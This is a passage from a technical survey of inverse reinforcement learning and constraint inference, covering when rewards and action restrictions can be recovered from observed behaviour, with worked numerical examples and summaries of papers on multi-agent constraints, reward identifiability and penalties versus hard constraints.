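where J is the expected total cost, πₖ is the learner's policy for task k and πₖᴱ is the expert's. The sum runs over the tasks, and the constraint player averages it over all the policies found so far. It wants to make the learner's behaviour expensive, but it cannot put a cost on anything an expert did in any task. The policy player then looks for new policies, and the game continues until neither player has much to gain.

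The apple and berry example shows why a change of task is so informative. An unrestricted target that values the apple at 1 and the berry at 2 goes right with probability 0.731. If the apple's value rises to 4, that probability falls to 0.119. A move right then raises the odds that the target is restricted by a factor of 8.4, compared with 1.37 in the original task, so one move right in the new task provides about as much evidence as seven in the old one. If the target goes left instead, the observer will not mistake its earlier behaviour for a restriction.

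Kim and colleagues tested the method on an ant robot in a maze with ten different goals. The robot could pass through the walls in the simulation but paid a cost for doing so, and the learner had to work out where the walls were from experts that went round them. The maze has 100 cells, of which 36 are walls:

| Source of the constraint | Cells marked as walls | Falsely marked |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 51 | 15 |
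| Ten tasks learned separately, then averaged | 52 | 16 |
| Ten tasks learned separately, keeping the strictest value for each cell | 69 | 33 |
| Ten tasks learned together | 36 | 0 |

All four constraints include every real wall, so they differ only in their false walls. The false walls learned from the single task would block the way to more than half of the goals. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them doesn't help, because each one is already too strict. When the tasks share a constraint during learning, an expert's route to one goal shows that the cells along it are safe for every task.

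The method does not always identify the true constraint, and Kim and colleagues consider that goal stricter than necessary. They prove that, after enough tasks and rounds of play, a policy trained under the learned constraint will be nearly as safe as the experts and get nearly as much reward, on average over new tasks of the same kind. This is enough for a learner that only has to act safely itself, but predicting a particular target requires more, since a constraint that is right on average may be wrong about the action being predicted.

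### Restrictions that agents place on each other

Some restrictions involve several agents at once. If two robots must stay at least a metre apart, where one may go depends on where the other is, so neither has a fixed set of forbidden positions. Zhang, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions*, infer such restrictions by assuming that each agent's path is locally optimal given what the others do. That is, no agent could lower its own cost through a small change to its path that the restrictions allow.

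They express this through the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test of optimality under constraints. Let J be an agent's cost, and let g be a function of its path that is at most zero if the agent obeys the restriction. With one restriction, the conditions are

∇J + λ∇g = 0, with g ≤ 0, λ ≥ 0 and λg = 0.

λ measures how strongly the restriction constrains the agent. The last condition allows λ to be positive only if the agent is exactly at the limit. Suppose two robots approach each other head-on, and each swerves just enough to pass one metre from the other. Each could have saved effort by swerving less, so λ must be positive and the minimum allowed distance must be one metre. If their straight routes would have kept them five metres apart, the conditions hold with λ = 0, and the observer learns only that the minimum allowed distance is at most five metres.

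The observer writes down these conditions for every agent in every recorded interaction, leaving the size or shape of the restriction unknown, and looks for values that satisfy all of them. A standard optimisation program can do this for many common shapes. Usually more than one value fits, so Zhang and colleagues count a path as safe only if it obeys the restriction for every value that fits the data. Any such path is safe because the true value is among them. In the five-metre case, the observer would plan to keep five metres away, which may be farther than necessary but will never be too close. The guarantee holds only if the recorded agents behaved optimally and the observer assumed the right family of shapes. However, when the observer wrongly assumed boxes and the true restriction was an ellipse, it still found a reasonable approximation made of three boxes.

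An observer that ignores the interaction between agents can seriously misjudge their behaviour. In a simulation of three quadcopters, an earlier single-agent method treated two of them as moving obstacles with no restrictions of their own. It failed to recover the third quadcopter's restriction and classified its path as suboptimal.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with one that models collision avoidance as a penalty that rises as the agents get closer. Each method learned from 100 interactions with different starting points and goals, then planned new paths. The plans based on inferred constraints never broke the minimum distance, while those based on inferred penalties broke it 36% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the constraint method, because the simulated agents had a hard limit, which the penalty method could approximate only by adjusting a single weight.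 Inferring constraints took 0.099 seconds on average, and inferring penalties took 0.069. In a separate test with a simple circular restriction, the program took 0.03 seconds for two agents and 6.24 seconds for 100.

### Chance, time and differing goals

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm is exact only if actions have deterministic outcomes. Of the 18 entries in the survey's table of methods, 13 can handle randomness in the environment. Only six are designed for demonstrations that cover just part of the environment, though an observer watching a single target will rarely have more complete ones. Only four handle more than one agent or task.

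None of the methods described so far needs a record of anyone breaking a restriction. The observer simulates the violations itself, by working out what an unrestricted agent with the same rewards would do. For cases where the observer doesn't know the rewards and so can't do this, Kim and colleagues mention a method by Lindner and colleagues (2023), which restricts a learner to mixtures of the policies that experts have demonstrated. If each of these policies keeps its expected cost within the limit, so does any mixture of them, whatever the rewards are. However, the learner can never do anything new. After watching a target that always goes right, it would always go right too, even if the left-hand path were open and the apple were worth ten times as much as the berry.

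Cho and colleagues extend the game between policy and constraint to rules over time, written as formulas in temporal logic. Their constraint player is a genetic algorithm that starts with simple formulas, such as "this quantity stays below some threshold until that one exceeds another", then combines and alters the best ones. A formula scores highly if the learner's past behaviour often breaks it, but scores zero if any expert breaks it. Longer formulas lose points, because a complicated enough rule could fit almost any set of demonstrations. The policy player then learns to earn reward while obeying the highest-scoring formula. Cho and colleagues report fewer violations than earlier methods on four simulated tasks. They also transferred a learned rule to a real robot, which had to keep a peg in contact with a shallow hole while inserting it. People can also read a formula and notice if it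 makes no sense.

Kim's and Cho's methods both still require knowing what each expert is trying to achieve. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its method, MOCI, takes a mixture of paths from agents with different preferences, without labels showing which agent produced which path. It estimates how likely each path is to belong to each group and uses maximum-entropy IRL to learn a separate reward function for each group. It then marks an unvisited state as forbidden, choosing the one that most increases the likelihood of all the paths together. It repeats these steps so that the estimates of the rewards and restrictions improve each other.

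In their experiment, agents crossed a 6 × 6 grid from one corner to the opposite one. Some preferred to walk on grass and others on rocks, and none could enter water. From ten paths of each kind, MOCI correctly identified the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary squares that neither kind of agent had visited. The agents had different preferences but the same start and goal, so their paths left the same parts of the grid empty. Kim's experts had ten goals between them, and together their routes ruled out every false wall. An observer may therefore learn more about what a group of agents cannot do by watching them head for different places than by watching many more of them make the same journey.

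## Which of these can be recovered from behaviour

How well an observer can recover a target's policy, value function, reward function and action restrictions depends on whether unlimited observation would determine each one, how many observations the observer needs in practice, and how much computation the recovery takes. The answers differ among the four. An observer can eventually learn a policy by counting how often the target takes each action in each state, though this may be slow. Watching under fixed conditions, however long, isn't enough to identify a reward function unless the observer adds assumptions.

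### The policy

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) starts by estimating the policy from counts, as fictitious play does. If the target keeps returning to a state, the share of visits on which it takes each action converges to the true probability, as long as the state includes everything the target reacts to.

A Boltzmann-rational target has some chance of taking each available action, so it eventually visits every state it can reach. An optimal target visits only some of these states, and an observer cannot recover its policy in the others from its behaviour.

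The observer needs about 300 visits to the fork to estimate the agent's 73.1% chance of turning right with an error of at most five percentage points, at 95% confidence. Estimating the policy about this precisely at every square of an 11 × 11 maze would take tens of thousands of moves. The computation is trivial, as long as the policy doesn't depend on a long history.

An estimate of an agent's policy holds only while conditions stay the same. Cao and colleagues give this as the reason to recover the reward function. They cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model built on the old rules will mispredict the effects of a new government policy.

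### Potential shaping

If the observer knows the temperature, the policy determines the differences between action values in each state, but not their level. Cao and colleagues prove that the level can be anything. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and choose any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward function then produces that policy with those numbers as its soft values:

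R(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′).

This leaves one free number per state. In ToMnet's mazes, specifying a reward for every move on every square would take 605 numbers. The policy supplies 484, so 121 remain free. The rewards in those mazes depended on only five numbers, and an observer who knows this can often determine the five from the policy. Much of the success of inverse reinforcement learning comes from assumptions of this kind.

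The freedom has a simple form. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied it as a way of adding hints to a reward function without changing the best behaviour. Choose a potential Φ(s) for each state, with zero where the episode ends, and set

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent now gains γΦ(s′) when it enters a state s′ and loses Φ(s) when it leaves a state s. After discounting, the loss on leaving a state exactly cancels the gain on entering it, so only the potential of the starting state remains, which no action can change.

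In the gate example, suppose the fork has a potential of 2, the gate has a potential of 0 and the discount factor is 0.9:

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on the near side of the gate | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Passing the gate | 0 | 1.8 |
| Apple | 1 | −1 |
| Berry | 2 | 0 |

Both reward functions make the target pass the gate with probability 0.707 and go right at the fork with probability 0.731, even though the shaped one seems to describe a target that enjoys passing gates, dislikes apples and doesn't care about berries. An observer that sees only these choices therefore can't learn which reward function is correct, however many choices it sees.

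The two reward functions can come apart when conditions change:

| Change | Chance of passing, true reward | Chance of passing, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| The right-hand path closes | 0.426 | 0.426 |
| Passing fails half the time and ends the episode | 0.460 | 0.677 |
| The discount factor falls to 0.5 | 0.489 | 0.681 |

An observer that knows the reward only up to shaping can still predict the effect of a new restriction that removes an action, because the bonuses and penalties for the remaining actions still cancel. They no longer cancel if passing sometimes fails, because the target gets the full bonus of 1.8 for trying, even when it never reaches the fork. They also fail to cancel if the discount factor falls to 0.5, because the bonus for entering the fork is still 1.8 but the discounted penalty for leaving it is only 0.5 × 2 = 1.

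The observer could assign the 1.8 to arriving at the fork instead of to trying to pass. That would give the right answer when passing fails, provided the observer also knew that a failed attempt earns nothing. But the target has never failed to pass, so the observer cannot infer the reward for failing from its past behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. If rewards may depend on the next state, then wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can imply any expected reward.

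### Which ambiguities matter

An observer doesn't always need the exact reward function. Skalse and colleagues compare what each source of data leaves open with what each use can tolerate:

| Unlimited data | What stays open about the reward |
|---|---|
| The target's Q-function | How an action's reward is divided among its possible next states |
| Choices of a Boltzmann-rational target | The same, plus potential shaping |
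| Choices of an optimal target that takes all its best actions | Every change that keeps the same actions best |
| Noisy comparisons between short stretches of behaviour | Only rewards for impossible transitions |
| Perfect comparisons between short stretches of behaviour | At least the scale, as well as rewards for impossible transitions |

The entries assume that the data cover every state the target can reach. An observer that wants to do the target's task itself in the same environment can use any reward function compatible with Boltzmann-rational choices, because all of these functions make the same policies optimal. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the observer needs to predict the target's behaviour under new dynamics.

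A target that makes mistakes reveals more than one that doesn't, because how often it makes them shows how strong its preferences are. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the mistakes having exactly the assumed form. It also requires unlimited data.

The comparisons in the table come from asking someone which of two stretches of behaviour is better. An observer can learn more from these comparisons than from watching, because they can ask about a single step on its own, while a choice of action always depends on both the immediate reward and everything that follows.

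### Watching the target under different conditions

Watching the target under a second set of conditions can separate immediate from later rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward function up to a constant. In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the target's behaviour, so the constant can't be recovered from it.

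In the gate example, suppose the observer watches two targets with the same tastes but discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. They pass the gate with probabilities 0.707 and 0.489, so passing is worth 0.882 more than staying to the patient target and 0.043 less to the impatient one. The targets differ only in how much they discount the fork, so the difference of 0.925 must be 0.4 times the fork's value, which makes the fork worth 0.925 / 0.4 = 2.313. The observer already knows that the berry is worth 1 more than the apple, so the berry must be worth 2 and the apple 1. This rules out the shaped reward. The observer still can't determine the absolute rewards for passing and staying, because the target never returns to the gate and raising both rewards by the same amount would change no choice.

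Other information can also make it possible to recover the reward function. If the target faces a deadline and its rewards don't change over time, its behaviour as the deadline approaches can be enough. Assuming that rewards depend only on the state also helps in some cases. When each action has only one possible outcome in a given state, Cao and colleagues require a chain of choices that connects every state with every other. In our example, the target chooses between the fork and the near side at the gate, and between the apple and the berry at the fork, but no chain of choices connects the two pairs.

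For two environments there is an exact test, which *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced. With n states, it requires that

rank [ E − γP₀, E − γP₁ ] = 2n − 1,

where P₀ and P₁ contain the transition probabilities of the two environments, and E links each state-action pair to its state. The columns of each block describe the changes to the reward that shaping can make in that environment. The condition holds when the only change possible in both is to add a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show why the constant matters. A reward function transfers exactly to a range of new dynamics, if these can vary in every direction, only if the observer knows it up to a constant.

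These theorems assume that the observer knows the policies perfectly. With a finite record, the observer learns very little when the conditions are similar. Suppose it sees 1,000 choices at the gate under each of two discount factors. The 95% confidence interval for the fork's value is about ±0.46 if the factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but ±3.8 if they are 0.9 and 0.85, although the theorem applies equally to both cases.

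*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which the observer gets the reward exactly backwards. An expert earns 1 whenever it is in state 1 and nothing in state 0. In one environment its actions have no effect, so it chooses at random. In another, one action in state 0 raises the probability of staying there by β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero. But if β is 0.01, the expert takes that action about 49.8% of the time, and an expert with the opposite reward would take it about 50.2% of the time. Starting from even odds between the two rewards, the observer would need to see more than 70,000 choices in state 0, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct one.

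Suppose a third environment lets the agent decide whether to leave state 1. The expert would leave 34% of the time, but the observer with the reversed reward would predict 64%. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of how different the environments are. If two experts' environments differ enough, an approximately correct reward transfers approximately to any dynamics. With a single expert, they can guarantee this only for small changes in the dynamics.

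One algorithm finds, with high probability, a reward function under which all K experts are within ε of optimal. The number of steps it takes is proportional to K²/ε², so halving the permitted error takes four times as many steps. The algorithm assumes access to a method that solves the ordinary planning problem, and solving that problem accounts for much of the computation in a large environment.

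An observer needs fewer environments if it can choose them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a small number of well-chosen environments is enough to recover the reward function of a target that behaves optimally, up to an additive constant and a scale factor. An observer that meets a stranger at a crossing can rarely choose the environments.

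### When the target's rationality is unknown

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the target turns rewards into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes the target as a pair (p, R), where R is its reward function and p is its planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the target's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the target's policy π perfectly and looks for a pair with p(R) = π.

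Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because a planner could ignore the reward and always output π. Suppose a target always takes the berry, wherever it is. At least four pairs fit:

| What the target wants | How it chooses | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|
| The berry | Takes the best option | Bring the berry |
| The apple | Takes the worst option | Bring the apple |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule | Nothing |
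| To do whatever it does anyway | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Stay out of the way |

Watching the target in more environments doesn't help, because each pair can account for whatever it does there.

The ambiguity matters more for helping than for predicting. All four pairs imply the same policy, so an observer that only wants to predict the target can use any of them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post that follows up the paper, makes the same point about scientific theories that always make the same predictions, since it makes no practical difference which one a scientist predicts with. But a helper has to decide which fruit to bring. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. With two fruits, a helper that tosses a coin achieves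 exactly half.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle which planner and reward the agent has. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits can generate π with one more short instruction, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. The last two pairs in the table take only a few instructions to build from π, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few instructions, so "wants the apple and chooses the worst" is about as simple as "wants the berry and chooses the best".

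They also argue that a realistic account of a person is more complex than these degenerate ones, because it must describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to specify both this influence and how it varies between goods. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so we can't tell from the policy alone which account is right.

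This last step is a conjecture, and the argument depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since somebody could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest program. The point about reversal is harder to avoid, because it needs only a language in which "minus" takes little code to write. Beliefs add a similar ambiguity. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* shows that if the observer may also choose what the system believes, every system can be described as ideally pursuing some goal, though the description may be trivial.

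### Ways to narrow it down

Armstrong and Mindermann's answer is to add "normative assumptions" about what counts as a plausible reward or as roughly rational behaviour. They point out that people often agree about what others want, which would be impossible without such shared assumptions.

Some of these assumptions are very weak. For a Boltzmann-rational target, the reversed account amounts to a negative temperature. At a temperature of −1, a target that values the apple at 2 and the berry at 1 takes the berry 73.1% of the time. Requiring a positive temperature rules this out, and every method that assumes Boltzmann rationality already requires this. The theorem therefore shows that these methods' conclusions about what the target wants depend partly on an assumption that behaviour cannot confirm, not that the methods must fail.

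The observer can also learn how the target plans from cases where some of the rewards are known. Suppose the target takes the berry over the apple 73.1% of the time. Adding a bonus of 1 to the apple would help show whether the target has a weak preference for the berry or a stronger one but chooses erratically. The bonus would reduce the berry's share to 50% if the target's temperature is 1, but only to 69% if it is 5. This test assumes that the target values the bonus as much as the observer thinks, and that it chooses with the same care whether the stakes are large or small.

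Another approach is to include known biases in the model, such as short-sightedness or inconsistent discounting of the future. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a method that starts from a noisily rational planner and adapts it to a systematically irrational agent. Such methods reduce the error, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that no realistic model of behaviour will be entirely correct. The usefulness of these methods therefore depends largely on how much harm a slightly wrong model does.

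*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out exactly how far a target can depart from each standard model before the observer draws faulty conclusions about the target's reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

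Suppose the berry, on the right, is worth 10 more than the apple, on the left, but the target slips and goes left 1% of the time. Its behaviour differs from the Boltzmann rule by only one percentage point. An observer that doesn't allow for slips will conclude that the berry is worth only 4.6 more. If the apple then gets a bonus of 7, the observer will expect the target to go right 8% of the time, but it will actually go right 94% of the time.

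An error in the discount factor can be just as damaging. Suppose a target is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a berry 20 steps away. If its discount factor is 0.9, the berry's reward is 8.2. An observer that assumes 0.95 will infer a reward of 2.8, and one that assumes 0.85 will infer 25.8.

In both cases, the observer still gets the direction of the preference right and predicts well under familiar conditions. It makes errors when it relies on the exact size of a reward, which predictions under new conditions often require.

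### Restrictions that leave a trace

Behaviour can reveal a restriction only if the restriction changes what the target does. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a target with a limit on accumulated cost behaves like an unrestricted one that receives a penalty for each unit of cost. If the target would have stayed below the limit anyway, the penalty is zero, and its behaviour does not reveal the limit.

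Suppose the target may go left at most 30% of the time. If it values the apple at 1 and the berry at 2, it goes left 26.9% of the time with or without the limit, so the observer learns only that any limit is at least 26.9%. If the apple's value rises to 4, the target would go left 88.1% of the time without the limit, but the limit holds it to 30%, so the observer can infer the limit.

The observer can do this only because it knows the rewards. A target that had no limit but valued the berry at 0.85 more than the apple would also go left 30% of the time. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour find that when the target obeys constraints, its behaviour may no longer determine its reward, even up to potential shaping.

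Hard restrictions are easier to detect when the forbidden action is tempting. For a Boltzmann-rational target with known rewards, the table gives the number of moves to the right, without a single move to the left, that the observer needs to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the left-hand path is closed. It starts from even odds:

| Value of the berry minus value of the apple | Moves needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
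| 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 447 |

If the target is optimal and prefers the berry, no number of observed moves can show whether it is able to go left, since it would never go left anyway. The same is true if the observer knows nothing about the rewards, because a strong enough preference for the berry could explain any run of moves to the right.

When the rewards are known, the main computational problem is the number of possible combinations of restrictions. A 9 × 9 grid has 2⁸¹ possible sets of forbidden squares, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴. Scobee and Sastry's greedy search considers at most 81 squares in each round, but it takes the reward function as given and so doesn't address the harder problem of inferring the rewards as well.

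### The four compared

| | What unlimited behaviour determines | What the observer must assume | Data and computation | What breaks under change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The probability of each action in every state the target keeps visiting | The state includes everything the target reacts to | Many visits to each state; simple counting | Predictions, after almost any change in rewards, dynamics, discount factor or available actions |
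| Value function | The gaps between action values, but not their level | Boltzmann rationality and the temperature; for the level, also an anchor, the dynamics and the discount factor | As for the policy, with more data for rare actions; gaps are quick to compute, levels less so | The old values, after the same changes |
| Reward function | The reward up to potential shaping, or up to a constant if conditions vary enough | How the target plans, what it believes, the dynamics and the discount factor | Data from clearly different conditions; usually repeated planning | Predictions under new dynamics or discount factors, if the reward is known only up to shaping |
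| Action restrictions | Only restrictions that change the target's behaviour | The reward function and how the target chooses | A few moves if the forbidden action is tempting, hundreds or more if not; a search over combinations | Predictions, if the restriction changes or a limit that never mattered begins to |

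## Whether an action restriction is more than a penalty in the reward

Suppose one target at the fork cannot go left, and another can but gets a penalty of 10 for doing so. Both value the apple and the berry at 1. At temperature 1, the second target goes left about once in 22,000 visits. An observer starting from even odds would need to see about 66,000 moves to the right, and none to the left, to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the target cannot go left. But if the apple is replaced with something worth 20, the target with the penalty will go left 99.99% of the time, while the other will still go right.

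Some researchers treat a constraint as a kind of reward term, because a suitable penalty produces the same behaviour in a fixed environment. On this view, an observer that models rewards needs no separate model of restrictions. Others reply that the penalty and the constraint produce different behaviour when the incentives, the dynamics or the task change. Scobee and Sastry add that a simple reward with a few hard constraints often describes behaviour more succinctly than a reward function alone.

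### The price of a limit

The case for equivalence comes from a standard method in optimisation, the Lagrangian. Suppose the target wants the highest total reward, with some preference for randomness, but must keep its expected total cost within a limit ε. It maximises

J(π, r) + H(π) subject to J(π, c) ≤ ε,

where J(π, r) is the expected total reward of policy π, J(π, c) is its expected total cost, and H(π) measures its randomness. Now replace the limit with a price ξ for each unit of cost above ε, refunded for each unit below it. The target then maximises

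J(π, r) + H(π) − ξ[ J(π, c) − ε ] = J(π, r − ξc) + H(π) + ξε.

The last term is the same for every policy, so the target behaves as if it had no limit and its reward were r − ξc. If the price is too low, it exceeds the limit. Raise the price until the expected cost is exactly ε, and call that price ξ\*. No policy within the limit can now do better, because it would also have scored higher in the priced problem. (If the limit makes no difference, ξ\* is zero.)

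Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this for any number of limits and write the modified reward as r − Ψξ\*, where Ψ holds the limited quantities and ξ\* the penalty per unit of each. Their proof assumes that some policy stays strictly within every limit and that the target prefers some randomness. Without that preference, the equivalence holds in only one direction. Suppose an optimal target values the apple at 4 and the berry at 2 but may go left, towards the apple, at most 30% of the time. It then goes left exactly 30% of the time. A penalty of 2 for going left makes the fruits equally attractive, so going left 30% of the time is one of the best policies under the modified reward, but so is always going left, which breaks the limit.

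For a Boltzmann-rational target at temperature 1, the same limit has a price of 2.85. The table compares a target that has the limit with one that has no limit but pays a fixed penalty of 2.85 for going left:

| Value of the apple | Goes left, with the limit | Goes left, with the fixed penalty | Price that would match the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 30% | 2.85 |
| 6 | 30% | 76% | 4.85 |
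| 1 | 26.9% | 2.1% | 0 |

The two targets behave identically while the apple is worth 4. When its value changes, the right penalty changes too, so an observer that keeps using the old penalty predicts badly in both directions.

Under the Boltzmann rule, no finite penalty is equivalent to a complete ban. With the apple at 4 and the berry at 2, limiting the probability of choosing the apple to 1% requires a penalty of 6.6, and limiting it to 0.01% requires 11.2. The required penalty grows without bound as the limit approaches zero. In practice, a large enough penalty is indistinguishable from a ban as long as nobody offers the agent a large reward for breaking it.

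### Learning a constraint as part of the reward

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the equivalence to simplify ICRL. Many ICRL methods solve three nested problems. They look for a cost function c, a price λ and a policy π that solve

max over c, max over λ, min over π of J(πᴱ, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc),

where πᴱ is the expert's policy and r is the known reward. The cost and the price appear only as the product λc. If the observer may multiply any cost function by any positive number, it can absorb the price into the cost and needs to solve only two problems. What remains is ordinary IRL with part of the reward already known. The condition excludes a network whose output must lie between 0 and 1, which is how Anwar and colleagues represent constraints.

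Hugessen and colleagues tested the simpler method on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of part of the space. They trained each version five times, for 5 million steps, and measured the reward earned before the first violation and the share of episodes with any violation. The main rival was MECL, an implementation of Anwar's method. The basic version of IRL generally earned more than MECL, though not always by a statistically significant margin, and it broke the constraints less often. The researchers then added three modifications:

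- a penalty on any cost the network assigned to the expert's own actions;
- separate estimates of future reward and future cost;
- periodic resets of part of the network.

With these, IRL earned significantly more reward than MECL on all four summary statistics and had a significantly lower violation rate on three of them.

The modified IRL method also worked when 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations for one robot broke the constraint. Both it and MECL kept violations near zero. The modified method earned more reward than MECL, but the difference was significant only when 20% of the demonstrations broke the constraint. An older IRL method earned no reward before its first violation.

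Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't show that IRL is always better. Their method and MECL used different algorithms to train the policy, and results varied a lot between runs. They also trained and tested each robot in the same environment, where a penalty and a constraint should in theory be equivalent. The experiments show that an observer can learn a constraint with IRL methods, but they can't show whether a fixed penalty would still work in a different environment.

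*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner et al., 2023) gives two reasons to doubt that a penalty in the reward can replace an action restriction. In some constrained problems, every reward function that IRL can infer from the demonstrations may also make an unsafe policy optimal. The optimal target with the 30% limit is an example, because only equal rewards explain why it takes both fruits, and equal rewards also make it optimal to always go left. The paper also shows that a single penalty may not explain behaviour in two tasks, even when the observer knows the rewards. For the same target, the penalty has to be 2 if it values the apple at 4, and 4 if it values the apple at 6.

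Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) reply to Hugessen's paper in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They compare ICRL with "inverse reward correction", in which the observer adds a learned term to the known reward. Their guarantee for ICRL requires 1/(1 − γ)² times as many samples as the one for reward correction, which is 100 times as many when the discount factor γ is 0.9. Both guarantees are upper bounds, so the real difference may be smaller. ICRL needs the extra samples to identify which actions the expert avoided would have earned more than the expert did, since those must break a constraint.

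However, a learned cost function transfers more safely. Yue and colleagues prove that it preserves safety in the critical regions that the old and new environments share, whereas a change in rewards or dynamics can cancel out a reward correction. At the fork, suppose an optimal target always takes the berry, worth 1, over the apple on the left, worth 4. A correction of −4 for going left explains this, but so does −1,000. If the apple's value rises to 20, an observer that chose −4 will predict that the target goes left. An observer that learned a cost for going left, and assumes that the target accepts no cost, will still predict that it takes the berry.

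Hugessen and colleagues answer that IRL and ICRL learn the same function, apart from its scale, so in a new task an observer can treat the function learned by IRL as a constraint and work out a new penalty. At the fork, the observer would raise the penalty from 4 to 20 or more and predict correctly. An observer can therefore learn a restriction as a penalty without losing anything, provided it doesn't keep the penalty's size fixed afterwards. But it should adjust the penalty only if the target really has a restriction. For a target that merely dislikes going left by 4, the adjusted penalty gives the wrong prediction.

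### Moving a learned constraint to another robot

Anwar and colleagues tested whether the constraint they had learned from the Ant robot, a limit on going backwards, transferred to an Ant with two disabled legs and to a simple point robot whose task was to move in a circle. Most of the Ant's state describes its own body, so for the point robot they relearned the constraint from the Ant's position alone.

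Both new robots reached expert-level performance with this constraint. They also never broke the constraints learned by two other methods, but with those constraints they earned less reward than robots trained with no constraint. One of these methods was the version of GAIL that had matched ICRL on the original robot. It added the logarithm of the network's output to the reward, so a forbidden action carried an unlimited penalty.

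The experiment supports transferring constraints, but it doesn't isolate the effect of using a constraint instead of a penalty. If a penalty fails because the incentives have changed, the robot should break the rule when the reward is high enough. The GAIL constraints instead forbade the robots too much. The difference in results may come from how the two methods trained their networks. The new robots were also trained to obey the constraint they received, so their success shows that the constraint was useful for controlling them. An observer could use it to predict an independent robot only if that robot followed the same rule.

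Anwar's method needs to know the Ant's reward. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, try to recover a transferable constraint without this knowledge. Their method works as follows:

1. Use IRL to learn a total reward from the demonstrations.
2. From a set of allowed task rewards, find the one whose policy comes closest to the demonstrated behaviour.
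3. Subtract this task reward from the total, and treat the remainder as the negative of a constraint cost.
4. In a new situation, combine the remainder with a new task reward, and adjust its price until no step costs more than the costliest step in the demonstrations.

In one task, a simulated robot had to carry an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15°. The researchers collected 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and tested the method in 6,000 environments with three types of object. Half of the environments had random start and goal positions. Across this and two other simulated tasks, the method's success rate in new situations was up to 72% higher than that of the next best method. The researchers also demonstrated the method on a real robot arm.

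The method learns the restriction as part of the reward, then uses it as a constraint with a new penalty weight, much as Hugessen recommends. But the observer decides in advance what counts as the task. For the tray, the allowed task rewards depended only on the positions of the tray and the goal, so a preference for keeping the object level could only be learned as part of the restriction. At the fork, if the allowed task rewards were for eating apples and berries, a target that never goes left would appear to strongly prefer berries and have no restriction. If somebody then swapped the fruits, the observer would wrongly expect it to go left.

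### Constraints that include the demonstrator's abilities

Even a correctly learned constraint may not apply to a different agent. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) distinguish the states in which an agent has already failed from those in which it can no longer avoid failing. The second set, which includes the first, is the backward reachable tube. For example, a driver heading towards a wall too fast to stop has not yet failed but is already in the tube.

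The size of the tube depends on the car. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s², and 50 metres if it brakes at 4 m/s². If the wall is too wide to steer around, a driver who never hits it will never be within 25 metres of it at that speed in the first car, or within 50 metres in the second. An observer who sees only safe driving can't tell whether the rule is "don't hit the wall" or "don't get too close at speed", because both rules lead to the same best policies.

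Qadri and colleagues prove that ICRL learns the second rule under ideal conditions. The method forbids states that an unrestricted agent visits and the expert doesn't. If both behave randomly enough, those states are exactly the tube. With several tasks, it is enough for the experts together to visit every safe state.

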